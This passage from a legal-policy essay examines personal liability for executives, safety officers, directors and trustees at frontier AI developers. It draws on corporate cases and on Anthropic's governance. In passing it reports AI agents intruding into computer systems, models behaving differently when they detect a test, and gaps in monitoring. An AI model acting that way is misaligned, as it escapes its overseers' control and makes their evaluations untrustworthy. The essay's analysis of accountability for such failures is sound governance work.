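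Prosecutors pursued others as well as the chief executive. The investigation took more than five years and produced five convictions, including his, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia, in *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison*. But a magistrate judge later recommended vacating his conviction after an inquiry found that prosecutors had failed to hand over documents, Courthouse News reports. An appeal court let the conviction stand in 2021 because the documents probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Blankenship* (2021).

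The case shows that prosecutors can convict a chief executive over safety, but they had advantages they would lack against an AI company. Mining has detailed, compulsory standards, and government inspectors had told Massey each time it broke one. Blankenship also supervised the mine closely and put some of his worst instructions in writing. A frontier developer mostly writes its own safety rules, and no government inspector visits its training runs. Outside evaluators such as METR could provide written warnings, but unless Tsetis's proposal were adopted, a chief executive who ignored one would not necessarily break any law.

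### Objections

Few chief executives could check for themselves whether a model's safeguards work, and Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* points out that a model may do things its makers didn't expect. But a chief executive can read a warning, ask whether tests are finished and pay for a second opinion. Blankenship didn't need to test the air in his mine to know that it was dangerous, because people who understood ventilation had told him. This argument is weaker when the experts disagree. Researchers at both Anthropic and METR were unsure whether Anthropic had crossed its automation threshold, and a chief executive who sided with the majority could be wrong without having been careless.

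Liability may also make a leader prefer not to know about safety problems. Coal industry associations made this argument in Blankenship's appeal, warning that mine operators would avoid close oversight if it could lead to a conviction. Wynn answered that recklessness was enough for guilt and included closing one's eyes to a safety standard, so operators could not protect themselves that way. A rule that requires actual knowledge, such as the first item on Tsetis's list, would not prevent this. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* makes a case for criminalising executives' recklessness. That would give executives less reason to stay ignorant, but someone would still have to prove that they had avoided finding out. Blankenship's knowledge was easy to prove because he received daily reports, which an executive trying to avoid liability could cancel.

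A third worry is that careful people will refuse the job and leave it to reckless ones. If Kutter is right that the choice of chief executive affects how a company behaves, this could do real damage. Coates and Srinivasan found the research on whether Sarbanes-Oxley reduced risk-taking inconclusive, and that research doesn't directly address who accepts the post. The risk depends largely on the standard of fault, because a careful candidate has much less reason to fear a rule against ignoring the safety team's written warnings than prosecution for every cyberattack a model carries out.

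Finally, some chief executives are founders who are hard to dismiss because they hold or share most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do. A board that can't remove a chief executive can't do much to punish one either. This strengthens the case for legal penalties, since a court can fine or imprison a founder without the shareholders' permission. Banning a founder from office is less certain to work, because the founder could use those votes to install a loyal successor unless the ban also covers directing the company from outside.

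### What a chief executive could truthfully sign

No chief executive could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, and Tsetis accepts that nobody can guarantee safety. The White House accord calls on companies to keep their models from breaking into computer systems, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. After the intrusions of 2026, an executive could promise to work towards this but could hardly swear that the company had achieved it.

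Sarbanes-Oxley suggests a more modest certificate, about what the company has checked and disclosed. Before a release, a chief executive could certify that:

- he or she has read the full risk assessment, including any objections from the safety staff
- the company tested the same version that it is releasing, with the same tools, or has listed the differences
- the company has asked its researchers about unexplained results and searched its logs for unauthorised access
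- the safety team received the time, staff and computing power it requested, or the certificate lists what the company refused
- the public version of the assessment fairly presents the private one
- the board's safety committee knows about every serious weakness that the company has found in its safeguards.

A chief executive could check whether each of these is true without being able to evaluate a model. The fifth item would have mattered at Anthropic in August 2026, because METR concluded that the public Risk Report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Amodei might have disagreed with METR, but he would have had a personal reason to compare the two versions first.

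The certificate would work less well in the hospital case. The chief executive would have signed in good faith that the company had tested the right version, because the head of safety had lied to him. It would help if she also had to sign a certificate, provided it covered only her own tests. She would then be answerable for a specific false statement, and he would be answerable if he had any reason to doubt it.

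Signing only before releases would miss internal deployment. Public companies certify their accounts every quarter, and AI companies could do the same for their internal tests and research. The wording would matter a lot. In June 2026, Anthropic hadn't yet noticed its models' intrusions, so Amodei could presumably have certified truthfully that he knew of none. But to certify that the company had searched the records of its past evaluations, he would first have had to order the search.

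## Can research leads and safety officers fairly be held responsible?

A chief executive who certifies a release relies on what researchers and safety staff have told him, which is an argument for making them personally liable too. Prosecutors and regulators have already pursued several specialists who worked below the top of a company, with mixed results, partly because some of these people had far more power than others.

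### Building, advising and vetoing

A builder makes the product, like the research lead in the pharmacy case, who controls how he trains the model and whom he tells about its odd behaviour. An adviser assesses the risk and recommends what to do, like the safety lead who asked for three more weeks. A veto-holder can stop the release by refusing to approve it. Job titles don't reliably show who has which role, because a "head of safety" might hold a veto at one developer and only give advice at another. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the company's policy and approves decisions under it.

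Large companies usually try to keep some of these jobs apart. The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model (2020) describes the standard arrangement. Managers who make and sell the product also manage its risks, separate specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. An auditor who designed a safeguard would have to assess her own work. If an adviser starts making the managers' decisions, the managers can stop thinking about risk, and nobody is left to challenge the result. The EU's code of practice for AI developers divides responsibility in nearly the same way.

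A veto fits awkwardly into this scheme. As at Anthropic, a safety officer who approves decisions needs somebody else to check them.

EU data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they comply, but cannot veto their decisions. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do this job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, that the officer may not also decide why and how the organisation uses personal data.

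The ban on dismissal is meant to stop employers from firing officers for giving unwelcome advice, which is part of their job. An employer can still fire an officer for theft or incompetence. European regulators say in their guidance that the officer is not personally responsible if the organisation breaks data protection law. The officer therefore has independence and access to top management, but cannot stop a project and is not liable for failing to stop it.

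### Uber's security chief

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating the company after a hacker stole data on its drivers in 2014. According to Judge McKeown's opinion in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan worked closely on Uber's response, giving the FTC a presentation, testifying to it and supervising at least two of Uber's official statements. In August 2016, he also became deputy general counsel.

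Ten days after his sworn testimony, Sullivan learned that hackers had got in again through the same weakness, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. They took records on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that they had signed, but he didn't tell the general counsel. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, took over in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

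In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowingly concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick gave him three years' probation, community service and a $50,000 fine. McKeown's court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June records that the justices declined to hear it.

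Sullivan had the authority to tell the general counsel or correct Uber's statements to the FTC, and the jury convicted him for hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it. On appeal, he argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. McKeown didn't decide whether someone without such a duty commits a crime by withholding information. She held that the jury must in any case have found that he wilfully caused Uber, which did have a duty, to withhold it. An employee can therefore be guilty even if only the company had a duty to disclose.

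A safety officer who covered up a break-in by an AI agent might be harder to convict than Sullivan was. The obstruction charge against him required a pending government proceeding that he knew about. The misprision charge required proof that someone else had committed a felony, which was easier to show because one of the hackers had pleaded guilty. If an agent breaks into a server and no human meant it to, there may be no felony to conceal.

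Kalanick faced no charges. At the sentencing, Orrick called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not been charged, but the prosecutor declined to answer, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. Uber had earlier paid $148 million to settle claims by the states. It then avoided prosecution by agreeing to supply evidence and witnesses against Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*. Such a deal can be a good way to get evidence, but it also gives a company a strong interest in showing that one employee was to blame.

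### SolarWinds and Boeing

Tim Brown ran security at SolarWinds. Hackers secretly altered the company's network software in an attack discovered in 2020, and the SEC sued him and the company in October 2023. The agency claimed that SolarWinds praised its own security in public while Brown and his colleagues described serious weaknesses in private. It also alleged that he signed internal certificates that executives relied on for the company's filings, much like the extra signatures that spread after Sarbanes-Oxley.

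In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about the company's internal controls and its statements after the attack. He let the SEC continue with a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped that claim too in November 2025 and can't bring the case again, so no court decided whether Brown had deceived anyone. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion". The law firm Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* calls the reversal striking because the SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial.

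Brown could identify weaknesses and press for repairs, but a security chief normally can't set the company's budget or approve its filings. In 2023, SEC staff warned the chief financial officer that he might also face charges, but the SEC sued neither him nor the chief executive.

Boeing's Mark Forkner had a narrower job than either security chief. As chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, he led the team that told the FAA how the new plane differed from the old one, so that the agency could decide how much training pilots needed. Prosecutors alleged that in about November 2016 he discovered an important change to MCAS, flight-control software on the plane, and hid it. The FAA then removed all mention of MCAS from its report, and airlines left it out of their manuals, according to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. MCAS was operating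 shortly before the two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

The jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022 after less than two hours, reports Koenig in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, though the evidence had looked bad for him at first. He had written to a co-worker that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", Courthouse News reports. There was also a motive, since simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane. But his lawyers told the jury that Boeing's engineers had never informed him of the changes, according to CBS News. One juror thought the real problem was a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", as the magazine Flying puts it.

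Forkner controlled what he told the FAA, but he had not designed MCAS, and if his lawyers were right, he didn't know enough about it to describe it accurately. Likewise, the person who advised on the launch in the pharmacy case had never heard about the stolen password.

Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing. The company acknowledged responsibility for misleading the authorities and agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, according to AFP's *Former Boeing pilot acquitted in trial over 737 MAX*. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a civil case in which the SEC accused him of misleading investors after the crashes.

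### The nearest human

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident often falls on a human who had limited control over the system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

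The 2018 Uber crash fits her description well. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The computer was driving, and Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was her failure to do so because she was looking at her phone.

The same investigators found several problems that Vasquez could not control. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove, and had cut the staff in each car from two people to one. It also did too little to supervise its drivers or keep them alert, even though people who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.

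An Arizona prosecutor announced in 2019 that she had found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez first faced a charge of negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

Vasquez could have put down her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Elish's argument requires only that Vasquez's share of the blame was out of proportion to her share of the control, and the investigators' findings support that.

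The other three cases fit less well, and two of them involve no automated system at all. The table compares them.

| Person | What the person controlled | What happened to the person | What more senior people and the company faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief | The response to the breach, and much of what the FTC heard | Conviction for two felonies; probation and a fine | No charges against the chief executive; Uber escaped prosecution by cooperating |
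| Tim Brown, SolarWinds's security chief | Internal warnings and some statements about security | Civil suit, mostly dismissed, then dropped | The company was a co-defendant; no suit against its top executives |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing's technical pilot | What he told the FAA | Acquittal | Boeing paid over $2.5 billion; its chief executive settled a civil case about investors |
| Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver | Whether she watched the road | Guilty plea to endangerment; probation | No charges against Uber or its managers |

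Sullivan was a powerful executive who chose to lie, so he is a poor example of someone with limited control. Forkner's prosecution fits Elish's account, but the jury acquitted him. Brown's case falls between the two because the SEC sued his employer as well as him.

Prosecutors didn't charge anyone more senior in any of the four cases. This pattern holds even for Sullivan, and it is broader than Elish's because it doesn't depend on how much control the specialist had. One likely reason is that prosecutors usually need to prove knowledge, and specialists leave the best evidence of it. They write the candid messages and speak to the regulator, while their bosses may only approve a summary. It's also possible that some of the bosses were less guilty. Four well-known cases can't settle the matter, and Blankenship's conviction shows that prosecutors do sometimes convict a chief executive.

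### What each position can fairly answer for

None of these four people built the product. The closest precedent for holding a builder responsible is probably the case of James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped create the software the company used to cheat on American emissions tests. Liang was not a senior executive, but he knew what the software was for, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

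That suggests judging honesty and outcomes separately. Anyone, however junior, can fairly be held responsible for lying, because people control whether they lie. In the hospital case, the head of safety wrote that the testing was complete when it wasn't. She deserves punishment for this even if she had no power over the launch. People should be held responsible for the release itself only to the extent that they could have stopped it.

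The research lead's duties would then be to report unexplained results, describe the model accurately and not interfere with its evaluation. He shouldn't be liable merely because he trained a model that someone else released without safeguards. It would be different if he had deliberately trained it to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did.

A safety officer who only makes recommendations should test competently, say plainly what she hasn't tested and send her warning to someone who can act on it. The safety lead in the pharmacy case did most of this. If the law made her liable for the launch anyway, it would hold her responsible for a decision that the chief executive made against her advice.

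A safety officer whose approval is required has less of an excuse. If she signs without reading the test results, she has failed to use her power, and it seems fair to hold her negligent. But she has a real veto only if she gets the results, has enough time to study them and staff who can check them, and can refuse without losing her job. If the chief executive overrides her refusal, it counts only as advice.

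### Leverage, silence or resignation

Some people expect personal liability to strengthen a safety officer's position. A manager who wants an early launch can dismiss a general worry about risk more easily than a colleague who says that signing would be a crime. The Record reports that Sullivan's lawyer told the court the case had become "a significant driver" of efforts to disclose breaches even where the law was unsettled. The lawyer had an obvious reason to say so, since he was arguing that Sullivan didn't need to go to prison for others to learn the lesson.

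Many security chiefs reacted with fear. Orrick received 186 letters about the sentence, and more than 50 chief information security officers signed at least one. Some wrote that they might be prosecuted just for doing their jobs. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) notes that the letters came from Sullivan's friends, family and peers, so they are not a fair sample of the profession. Orrick doubted that some of the writers understood the facts, because Sullivan's offence was concealment, not a difficult judgement about security.

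In 2024, Proofpoint, which sells security products, reported that about two-thirds of the security chiefs it surveyed were concerned about personal liability. Proofpoint paid for the survey and benefits when security chiefs are anxious enough to buy more protection. The result also shows only how they felt, not whether they wrote fewer warnings or left their jobs.

The effect on warnings probably depends on what the law punishes. Prosecuting someone like Sullivan makes it riskier to stay silent, because silence was his offence. The SEC's case against Brown was more troubling, since his team's frank descriptions of weaknesses became evidence against him. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared this would discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities. A security chief in Brown's position could protect himself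 by getting the public statement corrected, but he could also write less down, which he could do without anyone's permission.

AI developers would face the same problem if prosecutors could use a safety lead's list of unfinished tests against her. The law could avoid this by giving a defence to anyone who promptly sent a written warning to someone with the power to act. A chief executive who received the warning would still have to explain what he did next.

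Sullivan now tells other security chiefs to "demand transparency" from their companies and quit if the companies ignore them. The threat to resign gives a safety officer some leverage, especially if investors or regulators would ask why she left. But if she leaves, the company loses the person most likely to object and can replace her with someone more compliant. The public may not hear her reasons. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and told some that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

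### Refusing and staying

Without protection, a safety officer who disagrees with a launch can give in, keep quiet or leave. Protection for dissent would let her refuse and stay. The European rules for data protection officers offer a model, although she would need more than they provide if she also had a veto and could be liable for using it badly. A developer could promise that:

- only the board can dismiss her or cut her pay
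- she can take an objection directly to the directors, without the chief executive's permission
- the company keeps her written objections with the record of the release
- it pays for a lawyer who represents her and not the company.

The last promise matters because the company's interests and hers can diverge sharply, as Uber's and Sullivan's did. The first promise would help less at a company whose founders control the board.

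None of this would stop colleagues from leaving her out of meetings or giving her the results only a day before the deadline. European regulators' guidance counts a blocked promotion or a withheld benefit as a possible penalty, but it can be hard to prove why someone wasn't promoted.

Protection would also make it fairer to punish a safety officer who approves a dangerous model. Sullivan told Orrick that many security executives never reach a level where their companies listen to them, and that he had reached it and still failed to speak up. A safety officer who signed when she could have refused without losing her job would find it similarly hard to excuse herself.

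## Can directors and outside trustees be held responsible?

A safety officer's right to take an objection to the directors is worth little unless the directors act on it. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious dangers, but they rarely win, and the directors rarely pay anything themselves. Outside trustees who choose directors, as Anthropic's do, answer to even fewer people.

### The oversight duty

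Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what duties directors have. Caremark, a health-care company incorporated there, pleaded guilty to fraud after an investigation into its payments to doctors who sent it patients. It paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the wrongdoing. In 1996, the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information, including whether the company is obeying the law. He added that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

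Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test. Shareholders must prove one of two things:

- the directors never made a real attempt to set up a reporting system
- they set one up and then consciously failed to use it, for example by ignoring warnings.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, so even gross negligence isn't enough. The committee in the pharmacy case, which did nothing for five days after hearing about the launch, would probably escape liability unless shareholders found a message showing that a member had chosen to ignore the launch.

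Judges threw out most of these suits early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Inspectors' warnings had reached managers but not directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the court wanted evidence that the directors themselves had tried to monitor it.

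Shareholders, led by public pension funds from New York and Colorado, made similar allegations about Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. They said that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors had accepted the chief executive's assurances after the first crash. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, and two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. The victims' families received nothing from this case and had to bring their own claims.

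Until 2023, it was unclear whether officers, the senior managers who run a company, owed the same duty. Shareholders of McDonald's accused David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing women himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers do owe the duty, though usually only within their own area, and that they must report serious warnings upwards. Claimants still have to prove bad faith. By this reasoning, a head of safety senior enough to count as an officer could be liable for hiding a test result. Laster later dismissed the case before trial because he found that the directors had responded to the complaints and were therefore fit to decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst.

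A shareholder who brings one of these suits sues in the company's name. The reasoning is that directors look after a business for its owners, who bear the loss if the directors neglect it, while strangers can rely on regulators and negligence law. The shareholder usually has to persuade the court that at least half the directors couldn't fairly decide whether to sue, and any damages go to the company. The patients who went without insulin therefore couldn't sue the developer's directors for poor oversight. Even a shareholder's suit could recover only what the disaster had cost the company. If a model did great harm that nobody traced to its developer, the company might lose nothing, and there would be no damages to claim.

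Oversight claims are also much stronger when the company has broken a law. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds over the hacking of its software. The shareholders alleged that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its committees for two years, and the judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company. But the shareholders hadn't shown that the company had violated any law or that the directors had acted in bad faith. Directors of an AI developer could once have argued that almost any safety failure broke no law. California's SB 53 has weakened that argument by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a director who knowingly lets the company ignore its framework is now letting it break the law.

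Shareholders would find it hard to argue that Anthropic's board has no reporting system, because directors receive every Risk Report and quarterly updates on complaints, and the board has a safety and risk committee. Shareholders would instead have to prove that the directors had ignored a warning, and the first place to look for one would be those reports. For example, directors should have asked about METR's conclusion that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research, and they may well have done so.

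A board can't respond to warnings it never receives. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, lists scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew the truth well before outsiders. He thinks this risk is greater at a frontier developer, and cites Anthropic's disclosures to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover all its deployments, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. The law doesn't require perfect monitoring, but Anthropic's directors now know about these gaps, so they would find it harder to explain leaving them alone.

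### What the company can forgive in advance

In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, personally liable for gross negligence. They had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive, and Delaware's legislators worried that able people would refuse to serve on boards. In 1986, they let companies add an exculpation clause to their charters, and most large companies now have one. The clause frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, however serious, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law.

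Suppose the chief executive in the hospital case sends the directors a risk assessment, and they approve the launch without opening it. If they were merely careless, they would owe nothing under a standard clause. If they had agreed not to open it because they suspected what was inside, a court could find bad faith, in which case the clause wouldn't protect them.

Since 2022, Delaware companies have also been able to protect certain senior officers, but only against claims that shareholders bring for their own losses. In a suit on the company's behalf, a grossly careless chief executive can still owe damages when equally careless directors owe none. That seems roughly fair, because directors work part-time and depend on the chief executive for most of what they know.

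Exculpation removes only the threat of damages. A court can still order directors to act, and shareholders can still, in theory, vote them out. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

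Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business arm. The directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term good of humanity.

In July 2026, a Delaware court's decision in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* sharpened the difference between public benefit corporations and ordinary ones. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains that the court held directors of ordinary corporations to "the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of public benefit corporations must weigh other interests too. He told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors, for example, would have breached their duty if they had rejected Elon Musk's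 very high offer because they distrusted him with the public square (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

This gives directors more freedom to delay a dangerous model, but gives the public no right to sue if they don't. Under Delaware's statute, the benefit named in the charter doesn't create a duty to the public. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in a Reuters story published by KSL, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the lower figure matters there. Even if shareholders sue, directors have met their duty if they made an informed decision, without a conflict of interest, that a person of sound judgement could approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a disinterested director who strikes the wrong balance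 hasn't acted in bad faith, so an exculpation clause covers the mistake.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the legal form of a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them directly accountable to it. Under that form, though, a director can't claim that the law obliged her to put the launch date first. Another weakness is that the public interest is hard to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about it.

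### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give directors a reason to take the public interest seriously. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

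The trust holds a single Class T share, which it can't sell and which entitles it to no profits. Under the structure that Anthropic filed for its listing on the stock market, the share gives the trustees a say over four of the seven seats on the board. Boston 25 News describes how the company fills them:

- The trust elects three directors directly.
- Shareholders elect another three. The founders cast 50.1% of those votes, so they can decide the result.
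- The trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

The trust elects a majority of the board only as long as the nominating committee agrees, a condition many accounts leave out. Gadinis points out that a trust wanting to replace every director it had chosen might succeed with three and fail with the fourth.

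Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which can limit the trust's control of the board. Amodei is a founder of Anthropic, its president and the chief executive's sister.

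Before the listing, the trust had filled three of its four seats. Its picks were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the fourth seat was vacant and that the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei could have settled a dispute about his own launch.

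Liddell and Narasimhan make up the safety and risk committee. Both have run large organisations, and people in Narasimhan's industry know a lot about testing dangerous products, but neither is an AI researcher. Since the trust chose them both, replacing them may be its most direct way to influence how the board oversees safety. NDTV Profit notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The directors would have to do that. If the three elected by shareholders supported him, the other four would all have to vote against him, including the one who needed the nominating committee's consent.

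The founders use their 50.1% through Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the seven, so he helps elect some of the directors who oversee him. Founders can lose their places if they leave, sell too many shares or give the others "cause" to remove them. The share's special power starts to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. After that, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms.

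Delaware law imposes duties on a shareholder who controls a company, but these mainly bar the controller from enriching itself at other shareholders' expense. Since 2025, controllers have also not been liable for damages for carelessness. The founders would probably face little legal risk if they elected three directors with no interest in safety.

### How shareholders can overrule the trust

Anthropic always intended some stockholders to be able to change the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who had helped to design the trust, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers without the trustees' consent, which they called a failsafe. The required supermajority would grow over time, because a new arrangement might need early corrections but should be harder to undo once AI became more powerful.

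An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing what supermajorities it required. It also suggested that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to meet those thresholds. Mowshowitz reports that under the new share structure both companies will receive Class N shares, which generally carry no vote, and this reduces the worry.

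He worries more about the founders and employees, who in his reading can together overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters, based almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given away much of their wealth may care a great deal about Anthropic's mission, but they also work for the founders. If the trustees refused to approve a dangerous plan, they might have to persuade employees that refusing was right.

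The possibility of an override should reduce the trustees' blame only slightly unless someone uses it. A trustee who votes for a reckless plan can't excuse herself by saying that the founders might have overruled her. If they do overrule her, they take on the responsibility.

### Who can take a trustee to court

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as children whose parents have set money aside for them, who can sue a trustee who neglects their interests. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of particular people. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct and its public benefit. Because the trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, someone else has to enforce this duty.

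According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Outside investors can enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the votes attached to certain shares for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the litigation. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars.

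Everyone with these rights except the trustees stands to lose money if Anthropic delays a model, so they are more likely to sue a trustee who blocks a profitable launch than one who allows a dangerous launch. They would have a plausible argument, because the trustees have to consider stockholders' financial interests. State attorneys general can normally sue the trustees of a charity, but Anthropic's trust relies on a Delaware statute for trusts with non-charitable purposes.

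Delaware also allows a trust agreement to reduce trustees' duties and excuse almost any breach except their own wilful misconduct. Company directors have less protection because they remain liable for bad faith. A trustee with the fullest protection could ignore every briefing and might owe nothing unless a claimant proved that she did wrong on purpose. The actual exposure of Anthropic's trustees depends on the terms of their agreement.

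### When a trustee becomes a decision-maker

Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. A trustee with these duties is responsible for choosing competent directors and replacing any who repeatedly ignore danger, but not for a particular launch. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, it is fair to ask the trustees why they haven't chosen more people who understand the technical risks.

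Access to information gives trustees further duties. Under the agreement Morley and his colleagues described, the trustees can ask Anthropic for whatever they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. A trustee who never used this right can't easily plead ignorance.

Suppose the trustees in the pharmacy case had received their quarterly briefing on the fifth day, and it had mentioned the safety lead's advice. If they had the same powers as Anthropic's trustees, they couldn't have withdrawn the agent. Even if they had removed three directors that day, the other four could have left it on the market. But they could have asked the safety committee what remained untested and demanded an outside review. If they had done neither, it would be fair to blame them for that, but not for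 the launch.

The trust must, however, explicitly approve a Risk Report when a comparison with competitors' models plays a major role in Anthropic's case for going ahead, so a refusal blocks the plan. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, and this approval power is the clearest example. In such cases the trustees have as much power over the plan as the directors do, and should have to justify their votes in the same way.

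When five trustees vote together, each can avoid personal responsibility by blaming the group, as members of any committee can. Recording how each trustee voted, and why, would keep a trustee who had serious doubts from being blamed as much as one who never read the report.

Advice can also turn into a decision if executives always follow it. Under British company law, someone whose instructions the directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and owes many of the same duties as a director. Giving professional advice doesn't by itself make someone a shadow director. The same distinction would work for trustees. A trustee would be advising Amodei if she told him that a test looked weak, but she would be helping to run the company if she regularly decided which models Anthropic may launch.

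### The OpenAI Foundation

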